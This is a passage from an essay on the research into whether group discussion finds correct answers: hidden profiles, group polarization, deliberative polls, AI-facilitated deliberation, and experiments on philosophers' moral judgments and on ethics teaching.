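4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show the others why.

Psychologists call problems with demonstrably correct answers intellective tasks. On mathematical ones, a group usually adopts the right answer if even one member has it, a pattern called "truth wins". Laughlin contrasted intellective tasks with judgmental tasks, such as deciding which of two paintings is better, where the majority usually prevails.

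Many questions fall somewhere in between. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't prove it without a map to a friend who says Sydney. If a third person also says Canberra, the group will probably accept it. Laughlin found that on general knowledge questions, a correct member often needs this kind of support. In *Group deliberation*, Collins describes a 1938 experiment by Robert Thorndike in which groups gave the right answer only 79% of the time when most of their members had known it beforehand. In the remaining cases, members who had known the answer gave way to others who were wrong.

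Demonstrating that an answer is wrong can also be easier than demonstrating that another is right. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked people to discover a hidden rule from examples, either alone or in groups of four. A single example can refute a proposed rule, but several rules may fit all the examples so far. The groups were as good as the best of four individuals at rejecting bad hypotheses, but only as good as the second best at finding the correct one.

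The conditions can fail even when a puzzle looks purely logical. One group of Swiss students refused to say that a married person was looking at an unmarried one, although a member had worked out the expected answer. They could follow the logic but did not accept its division of people into married and unmarried, arguing that widowers and people in civil unions may not fit either category. Trouche and colleagues thought this objection was defensible and left the group out of their analysis.

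Sometimes nobody in the group has the necessary concepts. Iris Levin and Sara Druyan found in 1993 that discussing a physics problem made schoolchildren's answers worse. To solve it, the children had to distinguish the speed of a point on a rotating object from the speed of the rotation, which they had probably never learned to do. Trouche and colleagues suggest that, given what the children knew, the wrong answer had better arguments, just as people throughout history have had very good reasons to believe false physical theories. So even a group that always follows the best available argument can move away from the truth. The same could happen in ethics if people lack a concept they need, and they would have no obvious way of noticing.

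Parts of the prognosis case meet Laughlin's conditions. If Ines and Tomas disagree about which box the patient ticked on the admission form, either of them can settle it by finding the form. But if Tomas thinks Ines gives too much weight to the patient's control, she has nothing similar to show him.

### Information that only one person has

Groups can also fail when the answer would be clear to anyone who had all the facts. Suppose Ines, Tomas and a third colleague, Mira, want to work out whether the patient would wish to know the prognosis. All three know that the patient changed the subject when a doctor mentioned scans and once called a friend's doctor cruel for being blunt. Only Ines knows that the patient asked a nurse how long people with this illness live. Only Tomas knows that the patient has started to put a will in order, and only Mira knows that the patient was angry when relatives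 hid an earlier diagnosis.

Each of them has two reasons to think the patient would rather not know and one reason to think the opposite. If each fact counts equally, they would all vote that the patient would rather not know. But together they have three reasons to think the patient would want to know and only two against. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) created a hidden profile by asking groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good points. In one version of the experiment, each student read only part of the information, but the group together had all of it. The table shows how this made A look worse than B.

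| | Good points | Neutral points | Bad points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A, all information | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Candidate A, as each student saw it | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Candidate B, all information | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Candidate B, as each student saw it | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Stasser and Titus had groups of students discuss several candidates and choose one. When every student had read all the information about the candidates, 83% of groups chose candidate A, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When each student had read only part of it, groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. Discussion mostly failed to correct the students' distorted pictures of the candidates. Stasser and Titus claim only that most of the information favored A, not that A was the correct choice.

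They attribute the failure to what people mention. A fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one person knows, because any of the four can mention it. People also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. In the hospital example, the conversation would probably begin with the two facts that everyone knows, and all three people might take their agreement as a sign that they needn't say more.

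Researchers have found the same problem many times. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod. Groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it. Jarrett (2009) describes another meta-analysis, of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, in which groups spent most of their time discussing information that all members already had.

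Paying people to choose well doesn't solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the experimenters gave all members the same financial incentive to choose well, and most groups still chose the worse option. Their main difficulty was remembering the facts. Members could correct each other's mistakes about facts that everyone had read, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one person had read.

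People may fail to reach the correct answer even after hearing all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then had them read a record of a discussion in which all the information came out. Hardly anyone solved the hidden profile. People seemed to judge new information by whether it fitted the preference they had already formed. A judge who starts with a misleading impression may likewise fail to reach the truth by reading a complete debate.

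Groups are more likely to find the correct answer if they believe there is one to find. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), groups of students tried to solve a murder mystery, with the critical clues divided among their members. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, 67% did so, compared with 35% of those that believed they didn't. The more successful groups also talked more about the critical clues. People who regard a moral question as a matter of opinion might similarly stop looking for relevant facts too early, though the experiment did not test this.

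### Averaging the answers of small groups

Discussion tends to make people's errors less independent, and Condorcet's theorem assumes they are independent. One way to limit this problem is to let people talk in many small groups and then combine the groups' answers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. They asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each.

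The average of the answers from just four separate discussion groups, 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of the more than 5,000 individual answers given before any discussion. Discussion may have allowed people to discard wild guesses and share useful facts, while keeping the groups separate prevented a mistake in one from spreading to the others. But separation would not remove a mistake that everyone held from the start. Averaging also makes sense only for answers on a scale, so it can't settle a yes-or-no question such as whether a hospital should tell a patient their prognosis.

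### When the truth won

No experiment tested all the relevant conditions together, and discussion sometimes helped when one or more of them was missing. But groups were most likely to reach the right answer when:

- at least one member had the answer, or the members had all the necessary facts between them and mentioned them;
- everyone accepted the same concepts and the same way of testing an answer;
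- people who were wrong could check the argument for themselves, using what they already knew;
- members who were right could explain why, and spoke up even when others were more confident;
- members disagreed at the start but wanted the group to be right, or received feedback that exposed their mistakes;
- they believed that there was a right answer to find, and had not already settled on a wrong one for reasons that seemed good to them.

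## When does discussion polarize a group?

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they often end up with a more extreme version of their initial view. Psychologists call this group polarization. For example, a hospital committee that mildly favors telling patients a fatal prognosis would tend to favor it strongly after discussion, and one that mildly favors withholding the prognosis would tend to shift further towards withholding it. The name is slightly misleading, because the members of each committee usually end up closer together even as the two committees move further apart.

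### Why groups move further

One explanation is that members of a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose four committee members are deciding whether to tell a patient the prognosis. Between them, they know ten equally strong arguments, seven for telling the patient and three for silence. Before the meeting, each member knows only two arguments for telling and one for silence. Suppose also that each member judges by subtracting the number of arguments for silence from the number for telling. Each arrives with a score of 2 − 1 = 1 in favor of telling. Once they have shared all their arguments, each has a score of 7 − 3 = 4.

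All four are now much surer, though none has ignored an argument or tried to please anyone. If those ten are the only arguments, they were right to become surer. But perhaps they all trained in hospitals that tell patients everything, and so never came across four other good arguments for silence. With all fourteen arguments the score would be 7 − 7 = 0, so the discussion has taken them further from what they would think if fully informed. A group can polarize without anyone reasoning badly, just as the Bayesians can move apart after seeing the same evidence.

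The other main explanation is that people adjust their opinions to how they want others to see them. Ines may think of herself as a firm defender of patients' rights. If she discovers that her colleagues are just as firm, she has to take a stronger position to stand out. If they do the same, the whole committee becomes more extreme without hearing any new arguments. Members with doubts may keep quiet, which also makes the arguments the committee hears more one-sided.

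### Two cities and 500 mock juries

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 people in Colorado discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives were more conservative. On any issue with a right answer, at least one side must have moved away from it, because the two sides moved in opposite directions.

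*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie 2010), a later article on the Colorado discussions, reports that opinions within the liberal and conservative camps also became significantly less varied. Even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike. If people had only been pretending to agree with their group, their anonymous answers should have stayed the same. Discussion therefore seems to have changed what they thought, as the explanation from one-sided arguments predicts. But people can come to believe something they first said to fit in, so the result does not rule out social pressure.

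Juries show a more complicated pattern. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in total, that were deciding on punitive damages, which a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. When jurors rated on a scale how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is ordinary group polarization. When they chose a dollar amount, discussion raised it, typically above what the jury's median member had favored beforehand.

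Sunstein and colleagues explain this upward shift by a "rhetorical asymmetry": a juror who wants a larger award has an easier time persuading the others than one who wants a smaller award. For example, it may be easier to argue that a rich company won't notice a small penalty than to explain why a particular lower figure is enough. So discussion can favor one side for reasons that have little to do with the facts of the case. Discussion also made dollar awards more erratic, although combining several people's independent judgments would normally make them less so. The award one jury agreed on was therefore a poor guide to what another jury would have decided.

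### What happens when the groups are mixed?

Sunstein (2000), a legal scholar who worked on both studies, acknowledged that groups do not systematically polarize in the deliberative polls run by the political scientist James Fishkin. He attributed this to the polls' distinctive setting. A deliberative poll gives a random sample of the public balanced information about an issue and has them discuss it in mixed groups, to find out what the public would think if people had the chance to consider the issue properly.

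*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas. They had already answered a survey about 47 policy proposals. Their briefing papers gave arguments for and against each proposal, and a politically varied advisory committee had checked them for accuracy and balance. The voters discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, with moderators trained not to reveal their opinions, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Nobody asked the groups to vote or reach a joint decision. At the end, participants answered the survey again confidentially. A control group of 844 voters answered both surveys without receiving the briefing papers or joining the discussions.

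Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The table gives each party's average score on five of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after | Gap before | Gap after |
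|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 | 9.25 | 4.64 | 6.11 | 4.10 | 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 | 5.05 | 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond to use at 18 | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 | 4.14 | 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.94 | 3.5 | 2.96 | 4.59 | 4.98 |

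The gap between the parties narrowed on 22 of the 26 proposals, while opinions in the control group hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues count 20 proposals on which the parties depolarized significantly compared with the control group. These include rejoining a Pacific trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but Republicans went from opposing the agreement to supporting it, as Democrats already did.

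On 21 of the 26 proposals, only one party moderated its position. On refugees, for instance, Republicans moved much closer to the Democrats, while Democrats moved further in the direction they already leaned. On the minimum wage and the bonds, Democrats moved towards the Republicans, while Republicans became more opposed. So two camps can move closer together even while one becomes more extreme.

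People also came to feel more warmly about the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group barely changed.

None of this shows that people ended up with better answers. Members of a group can come to agree more, and two camps can depolarize by moving closer together, without their opinions moving towards the truth. For a question like whether the minimum wage should be $15, nobody has a known correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

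Some participants probably did become more accurate about the facts. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US fell from 79% to 40%. Fishkin's explanation is that many Republicans had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might cause crime (Colorado Politics, 2026). The discussions made clear that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Someone could accept both facts and still think that people who broke the law to enter a country should have to leave before applying to live there.

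### Do small groups polarize in deliberative polls?

The gap between the parties can narrow whether or not individual discussion groups become more extreme. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and colleagues tested whether groups became more extreme in 21 deliberative polls. Their data covered 372 small groups discussing various policy issues, for a total of 2,601 group-issue pairs.

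A group's average opinion moved towards the nearer end of the scale in only 45.4% of these cases. If discussion usually drove groups to extremes, that figure should have been well over half. Opinions within the group became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but the average change was tiny. Luskin and colleagues also looked for domination, meaning that the group moved towards the initial views of its male, richer or better-educated members, and found it slightly less than half the time.

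Luskin and colleagues judge discussion against the attitude a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, a standard very close to idealized deliberation. They acknowledge that nobody ever observes this attitude, so they rely on indirect evidence. They argue that social pressure would routinely produce polarization and domination, whereas weighing the arguments would produce each about half the time. Each occurred about half the time, so they conclude that people were mostly weighing the arguments.

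That conclusion seems too strong, since people who changed their answers at random would also move towards the extreme about half the time. Luskin and colleagues do show that participants moved by about a fifth of the scale on average, much of it in the same direction. Random changes would mostly cancel out, so the shift probably had a systematic cause. That could have been good reasoning, but also a slanted briefing or an impressive expert.

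The deliberative poll results are better evidence that groups need not polarize than of what prevents polarization. Luskin and colleagues credit several features of the polls: random assignment makes the groups diverse, nobody has to reach a joint decision, and moderators discourage shows of hands. The Colorado groups were like-minded by design, but the two kinds of study also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show which feature matters most. The briefing papers alone probably don't explain the results, since Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls, people who received information without discussing it changed their opinions little or not at all.

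Research on other kinds of discussion is also divided. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers in which about half found that deliberation increased polarization and about half that it reduced it. In the paper's own two large online polls, which together covered 32 countries, people who answered the same survey twice without deliberating gave more similar answers the second time. People who also deliberated converged on some issues and moved apart on others. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake the effect of repeating a survey for the effect of discussion.

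Goyal and colleagues also checked whether deliberation changed the order of participants from most to least in favor. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, opinions converge but the order stays the same. Deliberation changed the order more than repeating the survey did, on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. So participants weren't all just moving towards the middle together.

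In a third poll, held with American colleges, groups tended to move towards whatever position their members voiced, and more so when members backed it with good reasons and examples. The novelty of what people said had no similar link to how groups moved. This result fits poorly with the ten-argument example, in which people move only because they hear arguments that are new to them. But the finding is a correlation, and groups that gave better reasons may have differed in other ways.

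### Selection, framing and fading

People who give up a weekend to discuss politics with strangers may be unusually open-minded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* by comparing participants in America in One Room with the control group before the event. The two groups were almost equally likely to say that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons or were thinking clearly. They also did about equally well on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. This makes selection a less likely explanation for the results, though it can't rule out differences the surveys didn't measure. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that even well-run random samples include too few of the people least interested in the topic.

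The organizers also choose the proposals, the briefing papers and the experts, so they could steer the outcome. In reply, Fishkin and colleagues can point to the advisory committee and to neutral fact checkers who answered participants' questions. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Opinions also moved to the right on the economy but to the left on the other four topics.

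These are good replies to the charge of partisan bias, but they don't settle what counts as balance. In the ten-argument example, a briefing with seven arguments on each side would bring the committee back to zero. This would be an improvement if the four extra arguments for silence were as good as the others. If they were weak, and the case for telling was stronger, equal numbers would make people less sure than they should be. An organizer can't tell which is true without judging the arguments, which is what the participants were supposed to do.

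The changes in policy opinions also faded. Ten months later, participants' views had moved much of the way back, and Fishkin and colleagues could no longer detect an effect relative to the control group. But just before the 2020 election, participants planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers think the weekend had made people more engaged with politics.

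They also argue that fading does not matter much if the aim is to consult the public. An organizer wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and people naturally forget some of the arguments afterwards and go back to their usual friends and news. That is reasonable if people's opinions were better at the end of the weekend than the ones they returned to. But people would also change back if the company in Dallas had influenced them more than the arguments did, and the later surveys are consistent with both explanations.

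It is also unclear how far the results extend to moral disputes. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes deliberative polls as depolarizing opinion on complex policy matters, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to people's identities. Someone who learns that immigrants pay taxes can change their mind about a policy without feeling they have betrayed anyone. They may find it harder to change their mind about something their church or family treats as a test of loyalty.

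### Can AI help groups deliberate?

Bringing hundreds of people to a hotel is expensive, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to AI. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

1. The members of a group each write down their opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
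3. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system uses these predictions to choose a statement.
4. The members criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators, in what *Habermolt* (2026) describes as a large-scale UK study. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants approved of the revised statements more than the first versions, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The system initially weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but tended to give minorities more than a proportional share after processing the criticisms.

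These results are about approval and agreement, and a statement can win approval by avoiding the point in dispute. Ines and Tomas might both endorse "Doctors should be guided by what each patient would want" and still disagree about what to do for a patient who has never said what they would want. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes Volpe's criticism that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think deliberation should be designed to end in consensus.

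Other studies have mostly measured how people feel. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to allocate money to charities, and members felt about equally satisfied and equally heard with or without an AI facilitator. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that the effect of one-to-one conversations with an AI on hostility between political camps depended on how the researchers designed the dialogue, so such conversations do not reliably reduce hostility.

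Two recent experiments did measure accuracy. They gave groups hidden profiles, which are problems a group can solve only by pooling what each member knows. In one, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay 2025), 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But neither the AI nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on which city the groups chose.

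Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate. In some groups, an AI facilitator summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The facilitator did not know which candidate was best. Only 32.6% of groups without a facilitator chose correctly, compared with 56.5% of groups with one, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

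Some of this gain may have come from increased agreement rather than better judgment. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so a group in which two members were right counted as wrong. A facilitator could therefore have raised the score just by getting the third member to go along with the other two, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how often individual members chose correctly.

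Some evidence suggests that the facilitators also improved the discussion. For each candidate, the group had six facts that were each known to only one member. On average, groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 of these facts about the best candidate, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. But private facilitators improved the groups' choices just as much without significantly increasing the number of these facts that members shared. Even the groups that shared the most left more than half of the six facts unmentioned.

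## What does argument do to people's moral views?

Researchers who test whether groups can pick the best job candidate decide in advance which candidate is best. Nobody can do that for most hard moral questions, so studies of moral argument measure other things, such as whether people change their minds, whether experts agree, whether irrelevant details affect a verdict, and whether anyone behaves differently afterwards. None of these measures shows who is right, but some can reveal that a judgment is unreliable. For example, if Ines's verdict on the prognosis depended on which of two similar cases she had read first, something other than the merits of the case would be influencing it.

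### What philosophers agree about

Philosophers spend years examining arguments, so their opinions give some idea of where long reflection leads. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. Respondents split almost evenly over moral theory, with 37% favoring virtue ethics (which centers on good character), 32% favoring deontology (which centers on duties), and 31% favoring consequentialism. Some chose more than one.

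They agreed more about some particular questions, including two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

| Question | More common answer | Less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should you switch the trolley? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
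| Should you push the man? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
| Is abortion in the first trimester permissible? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 48% | No, 45% |

So people with different moral theories can still agree about what to do, but the agreement may come partly from a shared background. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and about three-quarters were men. Other academics in the same countries probably hold similar views on abortion and the death penalty without having studied the philosophical arguments.

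Philosophers did not obviously move closer to agreement over time. Among those who answered both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, the balance of opinion shifted by less than two percentage points on most questions. The largest shift, about six points, was towards not switching the trolley, which is the minority view.

### Are trained philosophers harder to mislead?

People's verdicts on the trolley cases depend on which case they read first. Those who start with the footbridge case usually say that pushing the man is bad, and many then say that switching the trolley is about as bad. Those who start with the side-track case tend to accept switching but still condemn pushing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other people.

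The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. After presenting the cases, the researchers asked about a version of the doctrine of double effect, on which killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. This would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading two pairs of cases in an order that encouraged them to judge the cases in each pair differently, compared with 28% when the order encouraged them to judge the cases alike. Even among those with a doctorate and expertise in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

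In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were encouraged to consider arguments against their first reaction. This group took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. Order influenced specialists no less. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% of those who read the switching case first rated the two cases as morally equivalent, compared with 56% of those who read it second.

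The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone intervenes. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other would have a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. In scenarios like this, 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble when they read how many would die, but only 32% did when they read how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Some people may have read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the difference more reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their result, partly because experts would probably know that the numbers were meant to be exact.

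This time, the order of the trolley cases had no detectable effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. About 60% endorsed it whichever order they saw. The evidence that order can change philosophers' principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases.

A wish to be consistent may cause part of the order effect. Someone who has just condemned pushing may feel obliged to condemn switching too, because the cases look alike. Consistency is usually a virtue in reasoning, but here it makes the second judgment depend on which case happened to come first. Meeting the angry patients first could affect Tomas in the same way.

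Later evidence is slightly more favorable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a large preregistered study of five kinds of framing. Overall, framing influenced moral philosophers, and not significantly less than it influenced laypeople. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do so when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant effect. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage for philosophers, but the laypeople's result would not have been significant after correcting for the number of scenarios tested.

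None of this shows what ideal deliberators would think. Participants whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked to reflect typically spent about a minute and a half on the first trolley case, and philosophers designed such cases to set strong intuitions against each other. Philosophers may well resemble ideal deliberators in other ways; for instance, they do unusually well on short problems with tempting wrong answers. But a hospital can't assume that a well-trained ethicist who thinks carefully for a few minutes will be unaffected by the order in which two debaters present their examples.

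### Do reasons change people's verdicts?

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. Participants then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. Reasons for the other side changed more minds than reasons for the participant's own side, but the effect was small. Most participants kept their original choice whatever they read. They also rated reasons for their own side more favorably, and their original choice predicted their final one much better than these ratings did.

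A single argument persuaded many people about the Linda puzzle, which has a demonstrable answer, but the reasons on both sides of a dilemma may all be good. Someone who has already weighed the danger to one person against the lives of five has little reason to change their mind when reminded of the five. So keeping one's first answer isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. The biased ratings are more worrying, because people seem to have judged the reasons partly by the conclusions they supported.

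People also change their moral judgments without being given any reasons. Rehren (2020) asked people the same moral questions at different times and found changes in their answers that reasons could not easily explain. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* observes that nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who changes their mind about capital punishment for no good reason seems inconsistent.

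Some psychologists think that intuition produces most moral judgments and that people find reasons for them afterwards. Their evidence includes moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a judgment after admitting that they can't defend it. In Jonathan Haidt's best-known example, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret and using contraception, and nobody suffers. Many people insist that this was wrong but run out of reasons. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) argue that reasons can account for such cases. For example, people might not believe that the act was harmless, despite how it was described, and that would be a reason for their judgment.

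Thinking about reasons can also shift verdicts in a particular direction. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, participants who had to reflect also judged pushing the man and dropping him through a trapdoor more harshly, although reflection made no significant difference to their view of switching. So reflection can change people's verdicts without reducing the effect of the order in which they see the cases.

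### Does studying ethics change behavior?

A person might accept a moral argument in a questionnaire but not act on it. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* reports a 2017 test of this by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, with 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it in a 50-minute class. The rest did the same with an article about giving to charity. Singer and Cokelet predicted that the students in the meat group would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

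Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. The researchers matched 13,642 campus food purchases to 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the meat group said that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. But in each group, only 10% of the students who used a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant bought a meal without meat. The voucher sample was small, so a modest effect might not have shown up.

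But in the class on charity, the students who read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid such spending. They may have resented the argument or realized how much it would require them to give up.

It was also unclear whether the argument or something else reduced the meat purchases. All the teaching assistants who led the classes on meat were vegetarians, and many students watched at least part of an optional film with footage from factory farms. Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel thought social influence probably mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a larger part.

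A follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), weakened some of the rival explanations. In it, 730 students read and discussed the same article, but only about half saw the film. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference to opinions. Opinions changed even among students whose teaching assistant had disclosed not being a vegetarian. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of purchases of at least $4.99, while a comparison group's purchases did not change. However, the researchers had purchase records for only 113 of the students in the classes, and the film may have made the reduction larger.

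Social influence still seems to have affected what students were willing to do. At the end of each class, they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged was 5% in one class and 79% in another. One teaching assistant said that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

The effect may not last, either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study of 215 students in economics classes at Occidental College, some of whom learned how meat affects the climate and health. The share of those students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, but returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

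The researchers chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about the subject think typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. They therefore expected good reflection to move students in one direction. But people who already object to meat may be more likely to write about it, and philosophers in the survey were almost evenly divided over eating meat in general. The purchases show that teaching an argument can change behavior, but they don't show that the argument is sound.

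A long career in ethics doesn't seem to make people behave better either. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other professors on behavior such as giving to charity, answering students' emails and returning library books, and found that ethicists behaved no better overall. Philosophers were more likely than other professors to say that eating meat was bad, but reported eating it about as often.

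### Arguments for giving money away

Donations are easier to study than diets, because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to read different texts. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared philosophical arguments for giving with stories about people charities had helped. In one experiment, participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise some of it to charity. *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) reports that people offered about $4 on average after reading either a physics textbook passage or an argument like Singer's, and about $1 more after reading about Mamtha, a girl whose family escaped from slavery in a sand mine. Adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference.

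The story may still have worked through reason. Firth's ideal observer needs a vivid imagination, and the story helps readers imagine one family's situation. But a charity picks its most moving successes, so a single story can mislead people about what their money will usually achieve.

Some arguments do increase donations. Schwitzgebel and Cushman held a contest to find one, and Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer won. They point out that $25 can save a child from going blind from trachoma, an eye disease, and ask readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, a paper that Schwitzgebel presented with Kirstan Brodie in October 2025, tested five promising arguments on 2,161 people. Out of a possible $10, those who read one of the arguments gave about $1 more than those who read a control text.

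A second experiment spread all 90 contest entries among 8,982 people. Arguments worked better when they mentioned children, described specific effects of a donation, or emphasized that a small amount could do a lot of good. Answering counterarguments was a poorer predictor of success. The cost of helping is relevant to whether one should give, so people were partly responding to good reasons. But an argument's success may depend more on how easily readers can picture a child than on how well it answers objections. Debaters who learn what wins by trying out arguments on people could likewise learn to favor vivid examples over answers to objections.

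### Moral verdicts in groups

In most of these experiments, each person read a text and could not reply to it. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had people discuss controversial scenarios at live events in two countries, with 3,288 participants in one study and 582 in the other. One scenario concerned a company that lets parents choose among genetically varied embryos. People rated how acceptable the action was, then discussed it in groups of three and tried to agree on a rating.

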